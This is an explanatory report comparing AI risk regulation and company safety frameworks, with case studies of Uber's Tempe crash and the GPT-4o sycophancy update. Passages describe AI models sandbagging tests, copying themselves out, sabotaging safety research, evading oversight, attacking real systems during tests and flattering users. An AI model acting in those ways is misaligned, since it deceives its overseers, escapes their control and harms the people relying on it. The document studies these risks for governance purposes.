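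Article 9 of the EU AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Their providers must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks, estimate them along with the risks from foreseeable misuse, and adopt measures against them. Before release, providers must test the systems against metrics and thresholds they defined in advance. The article describes a continuous process and doesn't require a complete list of risks before the first test. It also covers systems that a company builds for its own use, such as an employer's own hiring software, but most research and development before that use is exempt.

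California's SB 53 requires the largest developers of frontier models to publish and follow a framework explaining how they set and assess thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. The law doesn't require risk scenarios or set an order of work, but the legislature has in effect done part of the risk identification itself by defining catastrophic risk. The definition is a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, through a single incident of certain kinds, including help with weapons of mass destruction and a model evading its developer's control.

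The California law is also clearer than the others about internal use. A developer's framework must cover catastrophic risks from using its models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The developer must also regularly send summaries of its assessments to the state. New York's RAISE Act, which lawmakers amended to follow California's law closely, takes much the same approach.

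It is less clear whether European law covers models that a company has not released. The Code covers development and a company's own use of a model as well as release. But according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, the duties in Article 55 apply only when a company places a model on the market. The main cause of that breach was a research model that OpenAI had never released, so Europe's rule on reporting serious incidents may not have applied to it. However, the Act's preamble supports a broader reading, since it states that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. Until a court or the Commission settles the question, a company has grounds to argue that the law does not cover its most dangerous experiments.

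| Rule | Must companies identify risks before testing? | Does it cover internal models? | Legal force in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Code | Yes, in the full process | In its text, but the legal duty is unclear | Voluntary, but the Commission can fine companies that breach the Act |
| Article 9 | They must do both, but in a continuous process | Yes, if the system is high-risk and in use | Originally due in August 2026, with a delay proposed |
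| NIST's framework | It is the usual order | If the organisation chooses | Voluntary |
| SB 53 | No set order, but the law defines the risks | Yes | In force since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act | As in California | As in California | Takes effect in January 2027 |

Most of this enforcement is new. In August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing the Article 9 rules for uses such as hiring to December 2027 at the latest. Each breach of California's law can cost up to $1 million, a small sum for a company with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, the law's threshold for a large developer.

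American states have taken the most visible action so far, in response to the Hugging Face incident. The Next Web reports that 15 states told OpenAI to preserve its documents and that Alabama's attorney general later sent a subpoena. California sued in November. The states acted after an accident, and it is still unclear whether a regulator would act against a company that had caused no harm but had tested its model without a proper list of risks, which these rules are meant to prevent.

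### Named methods or "appropriate" ones

The Code gives AI developers much less detail than aircraft engineers have. An engineer who learns that a function is Level A can look up what to do next. For a model that might help with a biological attack, the Code requires "appropriate" scenarios, "state-of-the-art" evaluations and scrutiny in proportion to the risk. It gives examples of suitable methods, from question sets to trials with human participants, but has no table that matches them to levels of severity.

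The coverage measures used in aviation make little sense for a neural network. A language model performs almost the same calculations for every prompt, so a single harmless question could run nearly every line of its program. Testers could then report nearly full statement coverage without having checked how the model responds to dangerous requests. No replacement has a comparable record, so a regulator that chose one today would mostly be guessing.

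Named methods can also go out of date. ISO published the hazard-analysis part of its car standard in 2018 and had marked it for revision by 2025. AI changes faster than that. If a law passed in early 2025 had required Anthropic's first classifiers as a safeguard, within about a year it would have bound companies to a design that attackers had learned to get past. Companies might also train models to do well on a named benchmark, which would make the score less informative. Even in aviation, EASA treats the standard as an acceptable way to comply but not the only one.

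A developer who departs from the aviation standard must still meet the same requirements, ensure an equivalent level of software safety and get EASA's approval. Because the standard is the default, everyone can see when a company departs from it. AI rules mostly lack such a condition. When a rule calls for "appropriate" methods, a company chooses its own tests and explains why they were suitable, and a regulator that disagrees has to argue about the state of the research.

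The Code defines "best practice" as the methods that AI providers currently accept as best. If every provider tested lightly, light testing could become best practice. The term "state of the art" is meant to prevent this, since it refers to the forefront of research and goes beyond best practice. But companies employ many of the people who do that research and decide how much of it to publish.

Vague requirements also weaken the link between a risk's severity and the effort spent testing for it. Two companies could give the same risk the same rating, then test for a week and three months respectively, and both could call their work proportionate. A car supplier can also cheat, by rating a hazard C2 when it should be C3, but an auditor can then challenge that one rating in an existing document. A fixed table still requires judgement, but concentrates it in a few places where other people can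 check it.

Regulators seem right not to name particular AI tests, but they could be much more exact about the amount and quality of testing. The Code already does this in places. It treats 20 business days as enough for most evaluations, requires at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and normally calls for outside evaluators. Regulators could also tie the number of trials to the failure rate they allow for a safeguard. If the limit were one failure in 1,000 attacks, the developer would need about 3,000 independent attempts without a failure. For a worse harm with a limit of one in 100,000, it would need about 300,000. Anthropic's trials of its classifiers were already of that size, so the requirement would be demanding but possible, and it would still make sense after today's benchmarks are obsolete.

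## How AI companies order risk analysis, testing and release

Because European and American rules leave AI companies to choose most of their own tests, a company's safety framework usually determines which risks it looks for and what happens when a model does badly in testing. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all list a few severe risks first, then test for them. They differ in how they choose those risks and in what a test result can stop.

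The table compares the most recent frameworks from OpenAI (as summarised in *Our updated Preparedness Framework*, 2025), Anthropic (*Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2026) and Google DeepMind (*Frontier Safety Framework*, 2026). Some entries come from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, which compared how companies identified risks in late 2025.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
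|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 2, April 2025 | 3.4, July 2026 | 3.1, April 2026 |
| Who lists the risks | Staff, with outside advice | Staff, above a minimum list in the policy | Staff |
| What puts a risk on the list | Five published criteria | The company's view of which catastrophic risks matter most | "Early research" into which risks are most likely to become severe |
| Main risks | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI that improves itself | Known chemical and biological weapons, new ones, misaligned AI, automated research | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, manipulation, misaligned AI and automated AI research |
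| Tests | Frequent automated tests and slower expert studies | Tests of ability and behaviour for each threat model | Early-warning tests, then a broader assessment |
| Who decides | Leadership, on a safety group's advice | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | An internal governance body |
| What a bad result blocks | Release, or at the top level also development, until safeguards are sufficient | Nothing automatically, unless Anthropic is clearly ahead of its rivals | Broad release, until the body approves a safety case |

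Google's order is the closest to ISO's. Google DeepMind (2025) describes identifying risks systematically, analysing what the model can do, and then deciding explicitly whether the risk is acceptable. According to ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes to companies' terms, Google's governance body must approve a written safety case before the company releases a model widely. Of these steps, Google explains how it identifies risks the least. The Future of Life Institute found no method behind the "early research" that produced its list of risks. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the latest version of the framework an improvement, but says it still depends on the company's own judgement, with little outside accountability.

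At OpenAI, staff write one report on what a model can do and another on whether its safeguards work. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of safety leaders from across the company, reads both and recommends approval, more testing or stronger protection. OpenAI's leadership then decides. Accounts differ on who now does the underlying work. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

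OpenAI used the sequence that summer on a model called Astra. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that on 6 August, after several days of tests, the company decided it could not rule out the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. At that level, a model could find unknown flaws in secure systems, or attack well-protected targets, with little or no human guidance. OpenAI paused any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and planned to have government agencies and independent organisations test the model before release, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the first model to meet the threshold. Because OpenAI had acted while the result was still uncertain, it did not run Astra without the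 safeguards it turned out to need during the more than three weeks before that announcement.

### OpenAI's five criteria

Astra triggered this response only because cyberattacks were on OpenAI's list. OpenAI sets thresholds for an ability in advance if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

- Plausible: someone can describe a causal path from the ability to the harm.
- Measurable: tests can track how close a model is to having the ability.
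- Severe: the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost hundreds of billions of dollars.
- Net new: people could not already cause the harm without frontier AI.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: the harm is immediate, or nobody can repair it afterwards.

Abilities that meet all five criteria become "Tracked Categories". If an ability might lead to severe harm but doesn't yet meet the criteria, OpenAI can make it a "Research Category" and work on threat models and tests for it. Research Categories include working alone for long periods, sandbagging, undermining safeguards, a model copying itself and adapting to survive, and nuclear and radiological risks.

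The refund shop could apply the same criteria to its risk register, with a much lower threshold for severity. The disclosure of a customer's address to a violent former partner would meet the criteria, because the team can describe how it would happen and test for it, and the disclosure can't be undone. But suppose the agent talks 5,000 customers into store credit when the shop owes each of them $30 in cash. Together they lose $150,000, more than the shop expects to lose if every forged return succeeds. This risk would probably not meet the criteria, because the team has no good test for whether a customer felt pressured, and the shop could always repay people later, though in practice it might never learn that it should.

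OpenAI's first framework, in December 2023, tracked four risks, including persuasion, which it rated from low to critical. A critical rating meant that a model could convince almost anyone to act on a belief that went against their interests. In April 2025 OpenAI removed the category and said it would handle persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. These measures may work, but no published test result triggers them.

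OpenAI explained that persuasion did not fit the framework's definition of severe harm. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, finds this unconvincing, arguing that society may have to do much to resist manipulation but that this doesn't excuse the company, given what its own top risk level for persuasion described. The objection seems right about that level, since a model that could convince almost anyone of almost anything could surely help cause thousands of deaths. OpenAI has a better case at lower levels, where the harm would consist of many small changes of mind that are hard to attribute to a model.

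In May 2026, OpenAI again listed persuasion as a risk, now called "harmful manipulation", in its *Frontier Governance Framework*. That document covers the four risks that the Code requires every signatory to include. OpenAI (2026) says the document explains how the company's practices fit new laws, and that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation. The Preparedness Framework's own list of risks does not include manipulation.

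### When a risk has to be measurable

Of OpenAI's criteria, "measurable" most affects the order of work. The usual order is to identify a risk and then look for a way to test it. Under this criterion, a risk can't get the full set of thresholds and safeguards until a good test exists, so which risks get them depends partly on which ones can be tested well.

Sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on tests, is the clearest example of this difficulty. It could make every other dangerous ability look smaller than it is. The same concealment makes sandbagging hard to measure, so the better a model became at it, the weaker the case for tracking it would look. In the auditing game described earlier, even a team that was looking for sandbagging misjudged most of the models. OpenAI is developing tests for sandbagging, but meanwhile its published thresholds do not apply to it.

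The criterion can reasonably be defended because a threshold is useful only if someone can tell when a model has crossed it. The research categories also give staff a reason to build the missing tests. But OpenAI has published no deadline for moving a risk off the research list and no minimum safeguards for risks still on it. A company could set both before it can measure a risk. For sandbagging, it might assume that a model's true ability is somewhat higher than its score, and add safeguards early.

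Other companies' choices suggest that requiring risks to be measurable isn't essential. The Future of Life Institute reports that Meta required risks to be plausible, catastrophic, net new and irreparable, which is nearly the same list as OpenAI's but without "measurable". Anthropic's 2025 policy was closer to OpenAI's view. It left out persuasion because experts thought the ability was "not yet sufficiently understood" to make a commitment about it.

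Google added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025, five months after OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its own. Google told Axios that it had developed new tests for this ability, including studies with human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). A decision to list a risk can therefore lead to a test, as well as result from one. Studies with people are much slower than a benchmark, and participants may be on their guard because they know they are being studied. They are still better evidence about manipulation than a hacking score, which SaferAI had to use to estimate the risk from deceptive emails.

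### Anthropic's change from levels to reports

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy worked more like OpenAI's. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the policy defined levels of ability and matched each to a set of required safeguards, called an AI Safety Level. If Anthropic could not put the safeguards in place before a model reached the next level, it would pause development and release.

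Version 3.0 replaced this with one set of plans that Anthropic intends to follow whatever its rivals do, and another that it thinks the whole industry should follow. Anthropic's main reason is that the total risk depends on every developer. It argues that if a careful company stopped while others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace. It also says it can't yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. That February, Anthropic (2026) had already written in its log of policy changes that ruling out one of its research thresholds was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like.

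The policy now centres on a Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. For each threat model, the report must cover what the AI models can do, how they tend to behave, what safeguards are in place and how much risk remains. Anthropic must also use the report to explain how it chose its threat models, review earlier decisions and show why the benefits justify the risks. Internal experts write the draft and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for development and release. If the argument depends heavily on rivals' models being just as dangerous, the board and a separate trust must also approve it.

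Organising a report by threat model has the advantage that the report must connect a capability score with who has access to the model and which safeguards would stop them. The report also covers some models that Anthropic uses only internally. An order based on release alone would miss those models, as OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face showed.

But the new policy weakens the link between a test and a decision. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi objects that the policy contains no gate before release, and that reports every three to six months are infrequent for a company that releases a model about every two months. Anthropic partly answers the timing problem by promising a separate analysis whenever it releases a significantly more capable model. The Responsible Scaling Officer must also approve relevant decisions, but the policy specifies no result that would oblige the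 officer to refuse. Anthropic promises to delay a highly capable model until it has a strong safety argument only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The promise therefore does not apply when competitors are close behind and the temptation to hurry is greatest.

OpenAI has a similar but narrower exception. If a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its requirements, but only after confirming that the risks have changed, announcing the adjustment and checking that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk.

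Anthropic's threshold for automated research has already tested the new policy. One way to meet it is for AI to double the pace of progress. If a year of normal progress makes training nine times more effective, through larger computers and better methods, doubling the pace means fitting two such years into one:

9 × 9 = 81 times in a year

Anthropic must also find it plausible that automated research caused much of the doubling. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company told investors on 10 November 2026 that it had met the threshold. Anthropic based that conclusion on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had published an assessment that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, though it called that finding uncertain. The two conclusions are compatible because the assessment covered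 only one model, while the statement to investors concerned the company's direction.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that models from July had already passed the early-warning threshold, although METR agreed that they posed a low risk of catastrophe.

Anthropic doesn't have to stop anything when it crosses this threshold. Its plans for the threshold include ambitious security research, complete records of AI development inside the company, and Risk Reports with outside review. The policy requires outside review if the trust asks for it, or if a report has important redactions and covers a model that crosses the threshold. It isn't obvious whether a judgement based on future models counts as crossing the threshold. A clearer rule would start the review when the company first expects to cross it, because reviewers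 are most useful while the company can still change its plans.

### Safety cases

When Anthropic gave up fixed safety levels, it said developers should instead make a "strong argument" that their systems are safe enough. Engineers call a written argument of this kind a safety case. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system poses acceptable risk. For frontier AI, the argument is usually that the model is unable to cause the harm, that other measures would prevent the harm, or that the model is unlikely to try to cause it.

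A safety case comes after the tests and before the decision, because the tests supply its evidence and the person deciding needs its conclusion. But a team should outline it much earlier, since the outline shows which evidence is missing. Suppose the refund shop wants to argue that forged returns will cost it no more than $4,500 a year. It would have to defend four claims:

1. Forgers will make no more than 2,000 requests a year, at $45 each.
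2. They will use the kinds of forgery that the team tested.
3. The agent will pay no more than 5 percent of those requests in the tests.
4. It will behave in the same way with real customers.

The forged-record test supports only the third claim. If the team is 90 percent sure of each claim, and its doubts are independent, it should be only about 66 percent sure that all four are true (0.9⁴). An outline written before testing would show the team that it also needs to study past fraud and watch a small trial. If the team starts writing after the tests, it will be tempted to treat the claim it has evidence for as the whole argument.

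Anthropic practised making such a case before it had to. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) concluded that there was a very low but not negligible risk of Anthropic's models acting on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe. The company's policy at the time would have required an "affirmative case" about this risk once a model crossed a research threshold. Anthropic developed the format further in its Risk Reports of February and August 2026.

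Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, presents the argument about misalignment as eight numbered claims. Misalignment here means that a model acts on aims its developers would reject. The threat model has eight pathways to catastrophe, which include sabotaging safety research, leaving hidden flaws in code to help later models, and copying itself out of the company. As thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, explains, Anthropic divides the risk from these pathways into misalignment it knows about, unknown misalignment that appears in many situations, and unknown misalignment that appears only in particular ones. For each type, the risk is:

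probability that it exists × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards would not prevent

The calculation covers only the eight pathways, so Anthropic needs a separate claim for everything else, Claim 7, "Threat modeling is sufficient". Companies rarely state this assumption so openly, and doing so is useful because every safety case that starts from a list of risks depends on it.

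It is also one of the hardest claims to support. thezvi accepts that the eight pathways are a reasonable list of things that might go wrong, but not that ruling them out rules out other dangers. Anthropic designed its safeguards with those pathways in mind, so success against them is weak evidence about a danger nobody considered. A better check would be to have outsiders write pathways without seeing Anthropic's list, then see how many its safeguards would catch.

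The August report raised the misalignment rating from "very low" to "low". According to thezvi, Anthropic thought its claims supported "very low" but chose the higher rating because it had become less certain. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* links the change to recent incidents in which the company's models attacked real systems during tests. Raising the rating was sensible even though those incidents were not catastrophic, because Anthropic had failed to notice unintended internet access in its own tests, and several of its claims depend on noticing when a model misbehaves.

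ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that a second rating also worsened, though retroactively. Anthropic discovered that for eleven months some conversations had bypassed its filters for biological weapons, and revised its February judgement about known chemical and biological weapons. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, puts the number at 133 million exchanges with contractors. The risk was on the list and the filter existed, but the February safety case had relied on a filter that was switched off for part of the traffic. A claim that a safeguard works should therefore include evidence that it is running everywhere the argument needs it.

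Outside reviewers could check claims like this only if they can see the underlying records. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but did neither. Reviewers with only the report can find a gap in the reasoning, but they would have to take the company's word that a filter was on. METR had much more access for its November review of automated research, including extensive unpublished Anthropic data.

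### Scoring the frameworks

In a December 2025 assessment, Stelling and colleagues tried to measure how much 12 AI companies commit to in their frameworks. All six researchers were at SaferAI at the time, and three of them, Murray, Campos and Papadatos, also worked on the risk models and the risk management proposal described earlier.

They turned that proposal into 65 weighted criteria in four groups. Risk identification covers known risks, unknown risks and risk models. Risk analysis and evaluation covers how much risk a company will accept and how it turns that limit into measurable thresholds. The other two groups are treatment (safeguards) and governance. The researchers scored each company on every criterion and gave a quotation, their reasoning and a suggested improvement for each of the 780 scores.

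They also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score a company would get if it adopted the best practice among the 12 companies on every criterion.

| Group | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

Anthropic scored highest overall, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent. Most companies scored close to zero on promises to look for unknown risks, because their frameworks concentrate on fixed categories such as weapons and cyberattacks. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Most also used phrases such as "may consider" for important actions like a pause, which makes it hard to tell whether a company has kept its word.

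A typical company could roughly triple its score for risk identification by copying what its competitors already promise, so it can't easily argue that better practice is impossible. For risk analysis, even the best promises combined score only 39 percent. This may mean that the industry is careless, that methods for measuring AI risk don't exist yet, or that the criteria are too strict. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that some practices are still in development. They took their criteria from their own organisation's proposal, and other experts might have chosen different ones or weighted them differently.

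The researchers assessed whether each company had made a promise, and they accept that a score of this kind shows little about the promise's quality or whether the company keeps it. A company might run excellent tests that it never promised to run, or have a good framework and ignore it. Nobody could have discovered the gap in Anthropic's biological filters by scoring its policy.

The law may even make the documents worse. California can fine a company for breaking its own published framework, so its lawyers have a reason to prefer "may" to "will". A falling score could reflect legal caution more than weaker safety work. The lower score would still matter to regulators, because they can enforce only what the company has promised.

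The scores also go out of date quickly. Since the scoring, Anthropic has rewritten its policy and Google has published a new version of its own. The old scores remain a useful baseline for both, especially for judging whether Anthropic's "strong argument" is as easy to check as the fixed levels it replaced. Anthropic's newer policy would probably do worse on that criterion, although its Risk Reports include far more of the company's reasoning.

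### Who chooses the list

A company that writes its own framework also chooses which risks to leave out. Maynard calls these neglected risks "orphan risks" in *Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence* (Future of Being Human). Maynard compared documents that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published between 2023 and 2026, and concluded that a risk is more likely to remain in a company's framework if it is measurable, severe and easy to audit, and if managing it would not put the company at much of a competitive disadvantage. The "safety differential" is Maynard's term for the gap between the risks a company chooses and those regulators choose for it.

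Persuasion is the paper's main example. Maynard found little evidence that the danger had suddenly grown between April 2025, when OpenAI dropped it from its list, and May 2026, when OpenAI restored it. But the law had changed. The timing strongly suggests that regulation affected OpenAI's list, though it can't show that competition affected the earlier removal. OpenAI gave another reason for the removal, and Google included manipulation in its own framework. Google did so two months after the Code required signatories to address manipulation, so the law may have influenced Google too.

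Companies can reasonably argue that a short list of risks concentrates effort on the worst harms. Anthropic wants its policy to focus on the catastrophic risks it considers most important, and handles others through its usage rules and research on social effects. Google likewise says it defines its critical levels so that the most dangerous threats get the most rigorous treatment. Studying a single risk carefully takes substantial resources, as SaferAI's consultation with experts showed, and a company that spread its staff over a hundred risks might study none of them well enough to justify stopping a release.

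This is a good reason to test a few risks thoroughly, but a poor reason to leave the rest off the register. A hospital's emergency department treats a heart attack before a sprained wrist, but it records both patients. With little extra work, a company could record the risks it sets aside, with a reason and a date to reconsider each. Outsiders could then challenge particular exclusions, such as OpenAI's decision to exclude persuasion because it considers the risk not severe enough.

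A short list may also omit a risk that people broadly agree is serious. OpenAI and Google both set thresholds for cyberattacks. Anthropic's 2025 policy treated them as an emerging risk under evaluation, but its current policy has no threshold for them, and the August Risk Report has no threat model for them. thezvi understands the argument that cyberattacks alone may not be catastrophic enough to qualify, but still finds the omission odd. It looks odder after Anthropic's models attacked real organisations during tests over the summer. Anthropic does run filters against cyber misuse. But because its policy has no cyber threshold, whether it paused work on an equivalent of Astra would depend on its leaders' judgment at the time.

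## Missed risks, and safeguards that do not need a list

Anthropic knowingly left cyberattacks out of its thresholds. Companies also leave out risks by mistake, and may discover the gap only after someone is harmed. Two unusually well-documented examples are from Uber, whose experimental car killed a pedestrian in 2018, and OpenAI, which withdrew a ChatGPT update in 2025.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving software was travelling through Tempe, Arizona, at about 44 mph, with a human operator in the driver's seat. The car hit a woman at 39 mph as she pushed a bicycle across the road outside a crosswalk, and she died. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*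 describes what the software did second by second.

The software predicted an object's path partly from what kind of object it was. It predicted that a car or bicycle in a traffic lane would follow the lane, but it had no similar rule for a pedestrian away from a crosswalk. The investigators write that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The software could still predict a jaywalker's path from past movements, but only while it classified the person as a pedestrian, and it never classified the woman as one. It detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, then switched several times between labelling her a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. With each switch it discarded the record of where she had been, so it treated her as standing still or moving along the next lane.

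Uber's software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had worried that false alarms would make the car brake hard unnecessarily, so the software delayed braking for one second to let the operator take over, but did not warn her of the delay. After that second, the permitted braking could no longer prevent the crash, and the design did not allow hard braking just to lessen the impact. By a rough calculation from the investigators' figures, the car was about 22 metres from the woman it hit when the delay began, and full braking could have stopped it in about 20 metres.

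Tests against that design would have missed the problem, but Uber knew about pedestrians who cross away from crosswalks. It used motorised dummies on a closed course to train its operators to watch for them, and operators told investigators that they met such pedestrians routinely. An entry in the software's list of hazards, such as "someone crosses mid-block at night with a bicycle", would have given engineers a reason to repeat the exercise with the software driving. After the crash, a British research centre staged that crossing with an ordinary Volvo of the same model. The factory-fitted emergency braking, which Uber had switched off in its own car, either prevented a collision with the dummy or slowed the Volvo considerably.

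Uber's fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times without exposing the gap. In the 18 months before the crash, its self-driving cars had been in 37 crashes and incidents. Another vehicle hit the Uber car in 33 of them, and none involved an Uber car hitting a pedestrian.

Uber stopped its road tests the next day and resumed them nine months later, at no more than 25 mph. The revised software could predict that a pedestrian would cross mid-block, kept an object's earlier positions when it changed the object's label, and braked hard even when it could only make a crash less severe. In Uber's simulation of the accident, the revised software began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the woman. Uber also created a safety department. Previously, the head of operations, who had no experience in safety management, had handled safety as an extra duty.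 The NTSB recommended that Arizona require companies to have a plan for managing such risks before they test on public roads. The state had not changed its rules when the board reported, 20 months after the crash.

### The GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. This tendency to please the user at the expense of good advice is called sycophancy.

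OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed review. The update combined several changes that had each looked helpful when tested alone. One of them rewarded the model during training for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI thinks the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The review included automated tests, hands-on testing by experts, safety tests and a trial with a small number of users. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned malicious users, but sycophancy put the users themselves at risk. Staff had discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged it, and researchers at the company were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. But no evaluation in the release process measured sycophancy.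 A simple one could have described the same bad business plan to the model twice, once neutrally and once with great enthusiasm, and checked whether its verdict changed.

Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI weighed their unease against good test scores and a successful trial, and released the update. It now calls that the wrong decision. The trial was especially misleading because it measured whether users liked the model, and people often like flattery. Similarly, customers would probably give very high ratings to a refund agent that paid every claim.

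By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. It then promised to add sycophancy evaluations to the release process and to let bad behaviour block a launch, even if the only evidence was a rough measure or the testers' judgement. The second promise contrasts with OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, updated the same month, under which the company fully tracks only risks that it can measure. These changes may not fix the underlying problem, though. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, a critique by an outside blogger, argues that ChatGPT was already reinforcing some users' delusions and that the update made this much worse. If so, the version OpenAI restored had a milder form of the same fault.

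### Unforeseen, unlisted and underrated risks

A team can miss a risk because nobody thought of it, because somebody knew of it but it never reached the list, or because the team listed it and ranked it too low. Each cause has a different remedy, so after an accident it's worth finding out who knew about the danger beforehand.

Some risks are missed because nobody foresaw them. The remedy is to search differently, by involving other people, using another method or doing open-ended red-teaming. Probably nobody foresaw the scale on which OpenAI's agents cooperated against Hugging Face.

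Jaywalkers in Tempe were an unlisted risk. More brainstorming by the software engineers might have caught it, but asking the operators what they met on the road would have been quicker. Hospitals have had the same problem. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) describes two teams at English teaching hospitals that each ran an FMEA on the use of two antibiotics. The researchers compared the results with 22 incidents that staff had reported over three years. The teams had identified the type of failure in 13 of these. Seven of the other nine were missed doses, the most commonly reported failure, which neither team had listed. The reports were in the hospitals' own database, so a team that read them before its first meeting would have found the risk with very little effort.

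Uber underrated the risk of distracted operators. It forbade phones at the wheel and had a camera facing the operator in every car. Supervisors rarely looked at the videos, but in less than a year they still caught 18 operators breaking the rule. Uber dismissed nine of them. During the same period, it cut the number of operators in each car from two to one to run more cars. On the night of the crash, the operator was streaming a television show and spent about a third of the trip looking down. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision among the contributing factors.

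Adding "operator looks at phone" to a risk register would have achieved little, since Uber already had a rule against it. The company needed better evidence of how often operators broke the rule. Watching a random sample of the videos would have provided that, and might have persuaded managers to keep the second operator. Sycophancy at OpenAI was partly unlisted and partly underrated. Staff knew about it, but the company didn't consider it serious enough to delay a release.

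Chemical engineers draw a similar distinction. *Oversights and Omissions in Process Hazard Analyses* (2009), which draws on US accident investigations, describes hazards that earlier analyses had left "undetected or unappreciated". A more recent list of common mistakes from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers includes a third problem: teams identify a hazard, agree on a remedy and then never carry it out.

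### Estimating how many risks are missing

A team can't count the risks it has missed, but it can estimate the number by having a second team repeat the work. Suppose two teams study the refund agent separately. Team A finds 30 risks, team B finds 24, and 18 are on both lists. Team B therefore found 18 of team A's 30, or 60 percent. If it was equally good at finding every other risk, its 24 are 60 percent of the total:

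estimated total = (A's risks × B's risks) / shared risks = 30 × 24 / 18 = 40

Between them the teams know of 36 risks, so about four are missing. Biologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to estimate animal populations. They catch some animals, tag and release them, then check what share of the next catch has tags.

The estimate is uncertain even when the method's assumptions hold. With numbers this small, a 95 percent range would run from zero to about nine missing risks. The estimate also depends on which entries the reader treats as matching. If a stricter reader counted only 15 risks as shared, the estimated total would rise to 48, with nine missing.

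Shared blind spots are a bigger problem. Suppose another 20 risks arise in the warehouse, which neither team has visited. The teams' lists would not change and the formula would still give 40, but the true number would be 60, with 24 missing. The formula also underestimates the total when some risks are much easier to find than others, because both teams list the easy ones and the large overlap makes the search look thorough. In the hospital study, both teams left out missed doses, so comparing their lists could not have revealed the omission.

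In *Measuring Hazard Identification*, Caseley, Guerra and Froome (2006) applied the method to a British defence project in which two contractors competed to supply the same vehicle-mounted equipment. Safety auditors compared the contractors' hazard lists halfway through the assessment phase and again at the end.

| | Contractor 1 | Contractor 2 | Shared | Known in total | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
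| Halfway | 46 | 40 | 22 | 64 | 83.6 |
| Halfway, without features later dropped | 45 | 33 | 22 | 56 | 67.5 |
| End | 40 | 41 | 35 | 46 | 46.9 |

By the end, each contractor had apparently found about 85 percent of the hazards, and only about one was missing from both lists. Caseley and colleagues think the improvement may show the work maturing. But the estimated total also fell by about 20 after allowing for the dropped features, and so many hazards are unlikely to have disappeared. Part of the change probably comes from how people counted, because different auditors made the two comparisons and the contractors may have merged or reworded entries. Some of the omissions were surprisingly ordinary. One contractor missed inadequate ventilation, and the other missed excessive vibration.

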